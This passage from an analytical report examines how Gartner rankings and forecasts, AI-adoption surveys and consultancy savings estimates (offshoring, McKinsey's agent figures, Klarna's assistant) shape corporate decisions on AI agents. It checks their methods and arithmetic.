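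A ranking can affect how carefully software is installed. Pollock and Williams followed an IT manager whose organization was installing a SoftCo customer relations system. The manager was in regular contact with the Gartner analyst who rated SoftCo, and told colleagues that Gartner was watching three installations, including theirs, to judge SoftCo's ability to execute. SoftCo knew this and sent highly competent staff.

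Shortly before the launch, serious problems appeared and some of the IT team asked for a delay. The manager resisted, fearing that a delay would confirm Gartner's low opinion of SoftCo and that SoftCo would then invest less in products for the manager's industry. In an internal message, the manager acknowledged that they would go live "without adequate testing/training". They postponed once, then launched with many problems unsolved and had to shut the system down for several days. The manager told the Gartner analyst about the postponement and wrote that the project was going "really well", but kept quiet about the problems and the shutdown. SoftCo's rank did not change in the next chart.

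This is one case involving older software, and the manager was unusually close to the analyst. But it is direct evidence that a ranking led a company to weaken a risk control, which the studies of consulting and fashion could not have shown. Nobody at Gartner had asked for the shortcut. The case also raises doubts about the information analysts collect, because a customer who wants a vendor to rise in the ranking has a reason to hide the vendor's failures.

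### Selling advice to the vendors on the chart

Gartner sells advice to some of the vendors it ranks. Many vendors suspect that this affects their positions, and two have sued Gartner over a ranking.

ZL Technologies, a Californian company that sold email archiving software, sued Gartner for $132 million in damages over the label "niche player", according to Daily Research News Online's *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case* (2009). Enterprise Storage Forum's *E-mail Archiving Vendor Takes on Gartner's Magic Quadrant* reported ZL's complaint that Gartner put too much weight on sales and marketing, and so favored large vendors over small ones with better technology. A federal court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011).

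The judges reasoned that a position on the chart is an opinion, which nobody can prove true or false. Only one of the 15 criteria directly concerned the product, and the judges saw no indication that Gartner had tested any products. ZL's complaint about the method hurt its own case, because a ranking that depends less on testing is more clearly an opinion.

NetScout made the more serious accusation, that Gartner ranked vendors higher if they spent heavily on its services. Its complaint, quoted in iTnews' *Vendor sues Gartner over Magic Quadrant*, called the business model "extortionate by its very nature". NetScout had bought no consulting from Gartner. A draft of the Magic Quadrant dated 2 December 2013 placed NetScout among the leaders. On 3 December, NetScout told Gartner it would not take part in a day of advisory services. The next draft had it on the line between leaders and challengers,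 and on 5 December, after the lead analyst had "tweaked some of the weightings", it was well inside the challengers' quadrant. The analysts who sold advice also helped decide the rankings, and Gartner judged their performance partly by the revenue they brought in.

The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in 2020, even though the timing looks bad. Gartner's analysts were changing many vendors' positions at the time. Almost all of those vendors ended up in worse positions, NetScout's place relative to the others barely changed, and no message connected the changes with spending. NetScout's own expert found a correlation between spending and rank only by leaving out the two vendors that had spent the most, both of which ranked about level with NetScout or below it.

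In its defence, Gartner says it keeps ratings and paid advice apart as "two distinct channels", and Gartner (2017) argued that without independence "we wouldn't have a business". In CloudPundit's *Vendors, Magic Quadrants, and client status* (2012), an analyst who produced Magic Quadrants told vendors that being a client did not affect their rating, and that they should stop pressuring Gartner's sales staff.

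After the ruling, Gartner (2020) announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research", which overstates the result. The court found that NetScout had too little evidence of bias, and it compared claims of objectivity to puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable reader to rely on. *Software ranking mere opinion not fact* (Tushnet, 2009) reports that the trial judge in ZL's case had taken a similar view of Gartner's marketing.

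The expert's analysis is weak evidence on whether Gartner's clients rank higher, because it covered a single ranking. A better test would track many vendors for years to see whether their positions change after they start or stop paying. Even then, a link between paying and ranking higher would be hard to interpret, because successful vendors have more money to spend on advice. The advice may also help a vendor improve, or just help it describe itself in terms that fit Gartner's criteria. Vendors that don't pay could then rank lower without any analyst acting in bad faith.

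Vendors' spending also influences which rankings buyers see. More than 4,000 Gartner subscribers viewed the report that NetScout sued over, but online reprints bought by vendors received about 18,700 views. A vendor has little reason to buy a reprint of a report that criticizes it, so many readers probably got the ranking from a company that had done well in it.

### The hype cycle as a forecast

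Gartner's other well-known chart, the hype cycle, plots expectations of a technology over time. After a trigger, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary use. Gartner offers the chart as a view of how a technology "will evolve over time", so it is a forecast as well as a description.

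Published tests of the curve give mixed results. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that researchers had had little success verifying it, but found a rough fit in its own data on organic light-emitting diodes, a display technology. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's technology databases and found "incongruences". By contrast, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which went through all five stages.

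A rise and fall in attention is easy to find, but buyers need to know whether a recovery will follow. Some techniques, such as quality circles, fade without recovering. A fair test therefore has to include technologies that died out, because a sample of only those that survived will always show a recovery.

Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, discuss the description of the hype cycle as a "folk theory", one that people widely accept without systematically checking it. They think the term neglects the work that analysts put into their predictions. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the curve is accurate. An insurer can take the curve as a warning that excitement fades, but it is a poor reason to expect a disappointing AI claims agent to improve.

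### Gartner's forecasts about AI agents

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of "escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls". It also accused many vendors of agent washing, or selling older automation or chatbots as AI agents. Gartner estimated that of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents, only about 130 actually sold them. It didn't name the 130 or give its criteria in the announcement, so buyers can't use the figure to check a particular vendor.

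Gartner also cited a poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar that January. Of these, 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agents, and 42% said it had invested conservatively. Webinar attendees are not a representative sample of companies. The poll also measured investment, not cancellation, so it doesn't support the 40% figure.

Two months later, Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. In June it had expected 33% of them to include agentic AI by 2028. If "task-specific agents" and "agentic AI" mean the same thing, Gartner had raised the figure and brought the date forward by more than a year.

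Gartner revised the August announcement on 5 September. The first version, which Gartner (2025) distributed through news sites, forecast that agents "will drive" about 30% of revenue from enterprise applications. The revised version says agents "could" do so and calls this a "best case" for 2035. The first version also warned chief information officers, who buy software, that they had three to six months to set their strategy for agents. The revised version addresses that warning to executives at companies that make software.

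By then the trade press had passed the original wording on to buyers. On 2 September, Carey (2025), in *Gartner predicts 40% of enterprise apps will feature AI agents by 2026*, warned chief information officers that they had three to six months to act or risk losing ground to competitors. A Thai site still carried the old wording on 17 September. An insurer, for example, may therefore have hurried to meet a deadline that Gartner had since redirected to the insurer's suppliers.

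Most of these forecasts are vague enough that people could disagree about whether they came true. Gartner sells longer reports that may define the terms more closely, but the percentages usually circulate without the reports.

| Gartner's forecast | Due | What would decide whether it came true |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of enterprise applications include task-specific agents | End of 2026 | Which applications count, and whether an agent counts if customers haven't switched it on |
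| Over 40% of agentic AI projects cancelled | End of 2027 | When a project starts to count, and whether a finished trial is a cancellation |
| 33% of enterprise applications include agentic AI | 2028 | How "agentic AI" differs from a task-specific agent |
| At least 15% of day-to-day work decisions made autonomously | 2028 | What counts as one decision |
| About 30% of enterprise application revenue driven by agentic AI, in the best case | 2035 | How to split the price of a product between the agent and the rest |

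The first of these forecasts comes due at the end of this month, but agent washing makes it hard to judge. Gartner distinguishes an agent, which can carry out a complex task from start to finish, from an assistant, which depends on human input. Suppose vendors advertise 450 out of 1,000 applications as containing agents, but only 150 of the 1,000 contain one by Gartner's definition. The forecast would be right based on the advertised share of 45%, but badly wrong based on the actual share of 15%.

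Gartner's own later statements suggest that this gap is real in at least one market, software for supply chain planning. In May, Gartner (2026) warned about agent washing in that market. Most of the "agentic" features interpreted questions, made recommendations or held conversations, which sounds more like an assistant. Jan Snoeckx, a Gartner analyst, said that fully autonomous software must generate plans, select the best one and carry it out without a person. Vendors promising this before 2027 were overstating what was possible. Gartner also gave advice that an insurer can use more than any of the percentages, which was to start with high-volume tasks where mistakes do little harm, and to build in guardrails, audits and points where the agent hands over to a person.

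It is hard to tell whether the 40% in the cancellation forecast is high without knowing the usual cancellation rate for new software at the same stage. Gartner described most agentic projects in 2025 as early experiments, and companies expect to drop some of their experiments. An insurer that tries five agents and keeps the best three has cancelled 40% of its projects, and may be managing them well. A fall in deployment may not mean that projects are failing, either. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) cites KPMG polls of American executives in which deployment of agents rose from 11% to 42% during 2025 and then fell to 26%, apparently because companies were moving from trials to more solid systems.

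The forecast also doesn't separate its three causes, so a project that ends because the model costs too much to run counts the same as one that ends because nobody could say who approves a payment. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) opened by giving costs and unclear business value as the reasons, and left out the third, risk controls.

Pollock and Williams argue that analysts rarely have to answer for distant predictions, while people can check the short-term ones. On that view, Gartner risks little with its figure for 2035 and more with the one for this month. Pollock and Williams also discuss how a prediction can change what it predicts. Software companies that believe they have three to six months will add agents to their products, which pushes the total towards 40%. The cancellation forecast, by contrast, could turn out wrong because people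 acted on it. If companies take the warning seriously and set spending caps and approval steps from the start, more of their projects may survive.

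## What surveys say about the use of AI agents

Gartner forecasts what companies will do, but a board deciding whether to let an agent handle small claims will also ask how many other companies already use one. Its managers will probably answer with a survey. This autumn they could have reported 62%, 40% or 22%, depending on which consultancy's survey they used and which figure they took from it.

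### The main figures

Consultancies produce the surveys that boards are most likely to see. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents McKinsey's annual survey, and Deloitte's *The state of AI in the enterprise* (2026) covers similar topics. The most frequent is KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), a survey of senior people at large American companies.

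Other researchers have measured AI use in ways that depend less on executives. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares McKinsey's survey with a US Census Bureau survey and with payment records from Ramp, a provider of company payment cards. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the annual reports that large listed companies file with the American regulator. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites data from ActivTrak, whose software monitors how employees use their computers, and a much-quoted 2025 report from NANDA, an MIT initiative.

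| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts | Result | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 40% at firms with revenue of $1 billion or more, 22% at smaller ones | Consulting |
| Deloitte, 2026 | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries | Mature governance of agents | 21% | Consulting, audit |
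| KPMG, third quarter of 2025 | 130 leaders at US firms with revenue of $1 billion or more | Having deployed at least some agents | 42% | Consulting, audit |
| MIT NANDA, 2025 | Interviews, employee surveys and 300 public deployments | Generative AI pilots with no measurable effect on profit and loss | 95% | Nothing; university research |
| US Census Bureau, to 3 May 2026 | Representative sample of US businesses | Any AI, in any business function, in the past two weeks | 19.8% | Nothing; official statistics |
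| Ramp, September 2026 | More than 85,000 US businesses | Any payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% | Payment cards and software |
| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | Firms in the S&P 500 index | AI in production or deeply integrated, according to annual reports | 21% | Nothing; university research |
| ActivTrak, cited in 2026 | More than 120,000 workers | AI consistently embedded in a user's work | About 2% of AI users | Workplace monitoring software |

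Only the three consultancies' rows are about agents. Every company that uses agents also uses AI, so in any one group of companies the share using agents can't exceed the share using AI. Yet in spring 2026, KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) put agent deployment at 53%, and the Census Bureau found at about the same time that only 35.3% of businesses with at least 250 employees used any AI. The two surveys must therefore cover different companies, or their respondents must have understood the questions differently.

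### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap comes from company size. Most businesses are small, and small businesses use less AI. KPMG surveys only companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, while the Census Bureau's sample represents American business as a whole. The pattern is similar in Germany, where the development bank KfW found that 20% of small and medium-sized companies used AI between 2022 and 2024, compared with 36% of those with more than 50 employees (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026, *The Integrator Advantage*).

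A single figure for all companies therefore depends on the share of large ones in the sample. McKinsey's results on agents cover 595 respondents from large organizations and 1,035 from smaller ones. Combining the 40% for large organizations and the 22% for smaller ones in those proportions gives about 29%. A sample with equal numbers of each would give 31%, and one that matched the real mix of companies would give only slightly more than 22%.

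McKinsey weights answers to its AI survey by each country's share of world output. If 50 people answer from a country that produces 20% of world output and 50 from a country that produces 1%, each answer from the first country counts 20 times as much as one from the second. This makes the results more representative of the world economy, but it can't correct for any differences between people who choose to answer a survey about AI and those who don't.

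The people who answer these surveys tend to be senior. Of the 1,490 McKinsey respondents whose answers about using AI in their own work are broken down by rank, 72% were top executives or senior managers. Answers differ by rank. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 31% of executives and senior managers had experienced at least one negative effect of AI at work, such as stress or mental fatigue, compared with 47% of middle managers and individual staff. Senior people know what the company has bought, but they may not know whether anyone uses it. They may also miss tools that staff have adopted without asking, so their answers could either overstate or understate use.

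Surveys also differ in how they define an agent. McKinsey tells respondents that an agent can plan and carry out several steps in a workflow on its own. KPMG's published results for 2025 contain no definition, so agent washing may have inflated them. Wording affects official statistics too. In October 2025, 10% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and by early May the figure was 19.8%. Under the old wording, the share had risen by four percentage points in a year, so most of the jump probably comes from the new question, unless adoption suddenly accelerated.

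Reported rates of agent use may depend most on whether pilots count as use. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of large organizations were scaling agents and another 33% were experimenting or running pilots, so the rate could be reported as 40% or 73%. It could also be reported as much lower, because respondents answered separately for each part of the business. IT had the highest share scaling agents, at 12%, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

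### Measures that don't rely on asking executives

Yu and colleagues extracted the paragraphs about AI from each company's annual report and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score them from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI at the core of the firm's strategy and operations). American law forbids materially false statements in these reports, so companies have less room to exaggerate than in an anonymous survey. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Two thirds of the companies that scored 5 were technology companies. None of the 23 insurers scored 5, and only two (8.7%) scored 4.

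This measure may be too strict. A score of 4 requires a company to state that it expects a financial result from AI. Fiserv, a payments company, reported that it already used AI for customer service and fraud reduction but scored 3, which Yu and colleagues label "pilot". An insurer that runs a claims agent every day but doesn't mention the savings would get the same score. The scores do match other sources on which industries are ahead. Across industries, they had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's results and 0.87 with Ramp's in 2025, where 1 would be a perfect match.

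Payments and usage data also have limits. Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, points out that Ramp's data leave out free tools and purchases made outside its system, and that a company paying for a subscription may hardly use it. Benaich also warns against averaging such figures, because they describe different groups of businesses.

According to Young, ActivTrak's data show that 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next, but 57% spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. These figures are useful evidence about chatbots and assistants but poor evidence about agents, because an agent that processes claims overnight takes up none of an employee's time.

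### KPMG's figures for 2025

The rise and fall in agent deployment that Vishnyakova cites comes from KPMG's quarterly surveys, which show how much a result can change in a year. KPMG reports 130 respondents for each of the first, third and fourth quarters. Its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), which covers the second quarter, gives no sample size, so the table assumes 130. The fourth-quarter announcement also includes tables with 305 respondents, but these appear to come from a separate survey of three industries.

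| Quarter of 2025 | Share that had deployed agents | Approximate number of companies | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 14 | ±5.4 points |
| Second | 33% | 43 | ±8.1 points |
| Third | 42% | 55 | ±8.5 points |
| Fourth | 26% | 34 | ±7.5 points |

The margin of error shows how far a result could plausibly be from the truth just because a survey reached some companies and not others. For a share *p* and a sample of *n*, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share of 42% and a sample of 130, this is 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58/130), or about 8.5 percentage points. The true share in the third quarter could therefore have been from about 34% to 50%.

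A change between two quarters has a larger margin of error than either quarter's result, because both results are uncertain. If KPMG drew a new random sample each time, the rise from 11% to 42% was 31 points, give or take 10, and the fall to 26% was 16 points, give or take 11. Chance can explain some of the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it, because a gap of 16 points or more would appear less than 1% of the time if nothing had changed.

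The formula assumes that KPMG chose companies at random, but KPMG doesn't describe how it found them. If the same 130 companies answered both times, about 21 more of them dropped their agents, or stopped calling them agents, than started using them. If the companies differed, the mix of industries may have changed. KPMG's *AI Agents Move from Pilots to Production Across Industries* (2026) reports that 40% of banks had deployed agents in the fourth quarter, compared with 24% of asset managers and private equity firms. This gap is also 16 points, so at those rates, a change in the mix could explain the whole fall only if the first sample was all banks and the second was all asset managers and private equity firms.

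Other answers changed even more. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 14% of respondents agreed in the third quarter that new companies built around AI were taking market share in their industry, and 76% agreed in the fourth. The share of asset managers and private equity firms that had deployed agents rose from 24% to 39% and then fell to 19% in two quarters, with about 100 respondents each time. A change in who answered, or in how they understood the questions, seems more likely to explain the drop than half of the firms with agents removing them in a few months.

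KPMG's own explanation supports this. In *AI at Scale* (2026), Steve Chase, who leads KPMG's AI work, says that leading companies now have "more sophisticated definitions" of a true agent and are "professionalizing" the ones they have. If the stricter definitions caused the fall, then the 42% was too high by the later standard, and the earlier rise would also partly reflect what companies chose to call an agent. Yet KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) had described that rise as crossing "a critical threshold". When the figure fell, KPMG said the lower figure understated what leading companies were doing. Vishnyakova reports the rise and fall as a real surge and retreat, which shows how easily people drop the uncertainty when they quote such figures.

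The method changed again in 2026. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), with 237 respondents, put deployment at 54% in the first quarter. This total combined companies that were scaling or deploying agents (40%), coordinating several agents (9%) and "developing multiple agent systems" (6%), which add up to 55% because of rounding. Companies in the last group had not necessarily deployed the systems they were developing.

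By September the total had reached 62%, which KPMG describes in one place as deployment and in another as "building, testing, or deploying". The share developing or implementing systems of several agents rose from 6% in the previous quarter to 25%. If KPMG still adds up the categories in the same way, the other categories combined fell from 47% to 37%, and the whole increase in the total came from the multi-agent category, which includes unfinished systems.

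### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Critics of AI spending often cite a 2025 MIT NANDA report, which found that 95% of generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Young describes the report as preliminary, notes that later accounts disagree about the numbers behind it, and treats it as a sign of direction rather than a precise estimate. That caution is sensible because the report's 300 deployments were ones that companies had made public, not a random sample of pilots.

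The result is also narrower than the claim that "95% of pilots fail". If an insurer with annual costs of A$400 million runs a pilot that saves A$100,000, the saving is 0.025% of its costs. That would be too small to notice in the company's accounts, even if the pilot had paid for itself several times over. A pilot can also be worth its cost if it shows that an agent is not ready.

The finding that 95% of pilots have no measurable effect and McKinsey's finding that 37% of respondents attribute at least some of their company's operating profit to AI could both be roughly right, because a company can run many pilots. If each pilot has a 5% chance of a measurable effect, and a company runs ten unrelated pilots, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The figures could also both be wrong, since the 95% comes from a preliminary report and the 37% from executives judging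 their own spending.

Young also cites S&P Global, a financial data company, which found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in a year. That figure covers AI in general, so it can't be used to check Gartner's forecast of cancelled agent projects.

### How many companies control their agents

Surveys on controls come closer to what the insurer needs to know. Deloitte found that about 75% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, while 21% had mature governance for them. In KPMG's September results, 73% of leaders were confident that they could manage AI risks at scale, up from 57% a quarter earlier. In both surveys, leaders were judging their own companies. The results are compatible, since an executive can be confident without having mature controls, but a board would draw very different conclusions from them.

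KPMG also asks about particular controls, but its question covers the next 6 to 12 months, so the answers include plans. The share of leaders who were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require a human in the loop rose from 28% to 61% between the first and third quarters of 2025. Deployment also rose over this period, so companies may have become more cautious as they gained experience.

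KPMG also uses "human-in-the-loop" for a second option, in which a person validates the agent's output but doesn't oversee each action or decision. In KPMG's second-quarter *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 52% chose this option, more than any other measure. As with Allianz's use of the phrase, a board can't tell from this whether anyone at those companies checks a payment before it goes out.

In the most specific results, from September, KPMG reported that 49% of companies had defined high-risk situations in which an AI system may not decide on its own, and 43% enforced limits on what they spend on running AI. The results don't show whether these measures work. The spending limits only cap computing bills, so they would not stop an agent from paying 4,000 bad claims.

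### What adoption figures do to decisions

Theories of imitation suggest that a high adoption figure should push companies to buy, but there is little direct evidence that executives adopt agents because they see in surveys that their peers have. In KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2025, 78% of leaders said that pressure to demonstrate value to investors or their board was a critical influence on their AI strategy. That pressure could come from money already spent, so the result doesn't show that leaders were reacting to what competitors reported.

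After KPMG announced in January 2026 that its published share had dropped from 42% to 26%, its next survey found that the average company's planned AI spending over the next 12 months had risen from $124 million to $207 million, according to *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (KPMG, 2026). If executives followed the published share, the drop should have discouraged them. The rise is only weak evidence that they don't follow it, because the sample had grown from 130 to 237 people and nobody knows how many had seen the earlier figure. A proper experiment would randomly show some executives the 42% figure and others the 26% figure, then compare the projects and limits they approve.

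Even an accurate adoption figure would do little to help the insurer set its controls. An agent that recommends a A$500 payment for a claims handler to approve counts the same as one that pays A$5,000 without anyone's approval. For comparison with other insurers, McKinsey's breakdown by industry includes only 44 respondents from insurance, worldwide. If 20% of them reported scaling agents in some function, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

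## Savings estimates, from offshoring to AI agents

Even if the board knows how many competitors use AI agents, the insurer's managers need an estimate of what an agent would save to get the project approved. The easiest one to get is an estimate that a consultancy has already published. Consultancies were publishing savings estimates long before AI agents existed. In the early 2000s, a single McKinsey figure became a standard argument for offshoring, or moving work to a lower-wage country.

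### A dollar of work sent to India

In 2003, the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's economic research arm, estimated that each dollar of American work moved to India returned between $1.12 and $1.14 to the American economy. *US benefits most from outsourcing* (Chandran, 2003) reported that India gained another 33 cents. *Truth and consequences of offshoring*, by the economist Bivens, breaks down the higher figure.

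| What the American economy gains | Cents per dollar moved |
|---|---|
| Savings for companies, which go to investors or customers | 58 |
| Extra exports to India | 5 |
| Profits that American companies bring home from India | 4 |
| **Total before displaced workers find new jobs** | **67** |
| Earnings of displaced workers in their new jobs | 47 |
| **Total** | **114** |

Without the assumption about new jobs, the American economy gets back 67 cents for each dollar of work sent offshore, and a 14% gain becomes a 33% loss. Neither result is realistic, since some displaced workers find jobs quickly and others never do. For the economy to break even, displaced workers as a group would have to earn 33 of the 47 cents the institute assumed, or about 70%. Whether offshoring benefited the American economy therefore depended on the American job market, which companies' savings in India don't measure.

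The total spread faster than the assumption behind it. Techdirt's *Actual Numbers On Who Benefits From Offshoring* (2003) reported that each dollar would bring back at least $1.12, although it mentioned redeployed labour. An article in the International Herald Tribune, which McKinsey also put on its website, used the study to argue against limits on offshoring that several states were considering. By February, *Unlikely Offshoring Supporter* (2004), a staff report in the magazine *Workforce*, put the economy's gain at $1.14. It also reported that McKinsey wanted companies to buy insurance that would replace part of displaced workers' lost pay, so McKinsey itself didn't expect those workers to be unharmed.

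Other estimates also relied on this one. An American technology trade association hired the forecasting firm Global Insight to study the offshoring of IT work. According to Bivens, Global Insight assumed that offshoring cuts costs by 40%, a figure it took largely from the institute's study. But the institute had studied companies that already sent work to India, and these were presumably the ones that expected to gain the most from it. Global Insight applied their experience to the whole industry and assumed that sellers would pass all of the savings on to buyers. It then forecast that offshoring would add 589,000 American jobs by 2008. The same model predicted that the United States would gain 244,000 IT jobs over the period, compared with 490,000 without offshoring, but this result received less attention.

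Bivens, who wrote for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, had other objections. The United States has to pay for the services it now imports, and Bivens argued that the McKinsey Global Institute's 5 cents of new exports would leave 95 cents of each dollar unpaid for. That looks too high, because if the work costs 58 cents less in India, the import bill is 42 cents and the gap is about 37. Bivens's stronger objection drew on Paul Samuelson's argument about trade. If offshoring makes foreign companies much better at something America exports, such as software, American exporters may have to lower their prices, and the country could end up poorer even though each company that moved work saved money.

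The economists Mankiw and Swagel defended offshoring, citing McKinsey's estimate of a 12 to 14 cent gain. They saw offshoring as a new form of international trade, which creates winners and losers but raises incomes overall. They also pointed to early evidence that American multinationals with more staff abroad tended to have more staff at home. This evidence is a better argument than McKinsey's estimate, which assumed what would happen to jobs, although the pattern may only reflect growing companies hiring everywhere. Later research used changes in tax treaties to test whether expanding abroad caused the hiring at home, and found that the effect on domestic jobs varied with the circumstances.

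### What companies found when they moved the work

Even if offshoring benefits the country, a particular company may not save money. Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013), in *Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring*, studied how much companies had misjudged the cost of moving services abroad. The companies' errors tended to be larger when the tasks and the organization around them were more complex. Companies with more offshoring experience handled this complexity better.

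The hidden costs include extra supervision, training, travel and the correction of mistakes. The institute's figures imply that a department costing $1 million a year at home would cost $420,000 in India. Hidden costs of $200,000 would reduce the saving from 58% to 38%, which most companies would still welcome. It would take hidden costs of $580,000 to eliminate the saving. This may be why companies kept offshoring despite their complaints. But managers who had promised their board 58% would be in trouble at 38%, and would be tempted to cut supervision to recover some of the difference.

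In 2003, the computer maker Dell moved some corporate customers' support calls from India back to the United States after the customers complained about the service. Other companies still expect savings from offshoring. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia was hiring over 100 software engineers in India after dismissing hundreds of Australian staff, according to Information Age.

### Estimates for generative AI and agents

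McKinsey's best-known estimate for generative AI is that it could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. In 2023, its researchers listed 63 ways businesses could use the technology, estimated what each would be worth if companies adopted it widely, and added up the results. The range is therefore an estimate of potential value, not a forecast of what companies will have gained by a certain date.

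McKinsey's *Seizing the agentic AI advantage* repeats the range, on top of $11 trillion to $18 trillion for other kinds of AI. It also reports that more than 80% of companies see no material contribution to earnings from generative AI. McKinsey attributes this to companies mostly buying general office assistants, which save each employee a little time. If an assistant saves 1,000 employees 20 minutes a day, the total equals the working hours of about 42 people. But the company's earnings rise only if it employs fewer people or its staff use the time for something customers will pay for. The offshoring estimate had the same weakness, since much of the gain depended on what people did after technology or a foreign supplier took over their work.

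McKinsey's remedy is AI agents, and it illustrates the gains with a hypothetical call centre at three stages.

| How the call centre uses AI | What staff still do | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds articles, summarises cases and drafts replies | Handle every case | 5–10% in productivity and resolution time |
| Agents join the existing process and resolve simple problems | Handle most cases | 20–40% less time, 30–50% smaller backlog |
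| Agents run a redesigned process, and can issue refunds, reorder goods and change accounts | Take over when an agent is uncertain or a case is unusual | Up to 80% of common incidents resolved autonomously, 60–90% less time to resolve them |

The gains rise with the agents' autonomy. In the last row, agents pay refunds without approval, and a person steps in only if the agent detects a problem. An insurer whose claims handlers approve every payment shouldn't put the last row's savings in its business case. McKinsey discusses governance and new risks elsewhere in the report, but its call-centre figures don't deduct the cost of approvals, logs or mistaken refunds.

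Resolving 80% of common incidents can save much less than 80% of the work. Suppose our insurer receives 1,000 enquiries a day. Of these, 600 are common ones that take five minutes each, and 400 are harder ones that take 20 minutes each. Staff spend 11,000 minutes on them in total. An agent that resolves 80% of the common enquiries saves 480 × 5 = 2,400 minutes, or about 22% of the work. That might well justify buying the agent, but it would not let the insurer close most of the call centre, as a board might expect from the 80% figure.

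McKinsey adds three cases from its AI business, QuantumBlack. In one, teams that adopted agents early at a large bank cut the time and effort of rewriting old software by more than half. The gains in the other two are potential. A market research firm with more than 500 people checking and organising data expected to save over $3 million a year with a system not yet in production. McKinsey puts the firm's potential productivity gain at more than 60%, but $3 million is about $6,000 per person. Either the gain applies to a small part of their work, or the firm expects to turn little of it into lower costs.

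Estimates like these can influence a company without determining what it decides. Showing that an estimate drove a decision would require a board paper that relied on it or a manager's account of what the company would have done otherwise, and companies seldom publish either. Three customer-service deployments are documented well enough in public to compare the claimed savings with what followed. In each of them, the company's own claims are much easier to find than any adviser's.

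### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched an AI assistant for customer service in 2024, using OpenAI's technology. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time human agents. Replacing 700 contractors saved about $40 million a year, or about $57,000 per contractor, according to *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, published by Klarna investor Sequoia Capital.

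In November 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company's AI assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. Yet Klarna spent $53 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier.

Both can be true, because a saving is measured against what the company would otherwise have spent. If the $60 million is a yearly figure, the assistant saved $15 million in that quarter, compared with $10 million in the same quarter of 2024, when the rate was $40 million a year. On those figures, costs without the assistant would have risen by 26%, from $54 million to $68 million. Klarna's revenue also grew by 26%, so the claim is plausible if service costs would otherwise have kept pace with revenue. But Siemiatkowski may have meant the total since 2024, in which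 case the yearly saving is much smaller.

The costs were still rising in 2026. Klarna (2026) reported $58 million for the second quarter, up 14% from $51 million. Revenue grew by 27% over the same period, so the costs fell as a share of revenue. But the number of active customers grew by only 8%, so the cost per customer rose by about 5%. A manager could accurately use the same accounts to show that service had become cheaper relative to revenue or more expensive per customer. The cost line also covers operations other than customer service, so it isn't enough to judge how well the assistant performs.

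In 2025, Klarna began hiring human agents again, which Finextra described as an acknowledgment that people often want to talk to a human. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment". Klarna maintained that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. Siemiatkowski disputed that the project had failed, saying in OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* that Klarna was giving AI more of the work.

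In 2026, the assistant answers the easy questions, and Klarna recruits some of its own customers to work as customer service agents when they choose. Customer Experience Dive reported that Siemiatkowski called human help a "VIP experience" but wanted everyone who asked for it to get it, and that he conceded there had been too much focus on cost. He said the agents the assistant displaced had worked for outside service companies, which moved them to other clients, though Customer Experience Dive had earlier written that Klarna laid off workers.

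Klarna has pointed to a 49% fall in headcount since late 2022, with revenue up 104%, as proof of what AI can do. If the human agents it displaced were never on Klarna's payroll, replacing them can't account for any of that fall.

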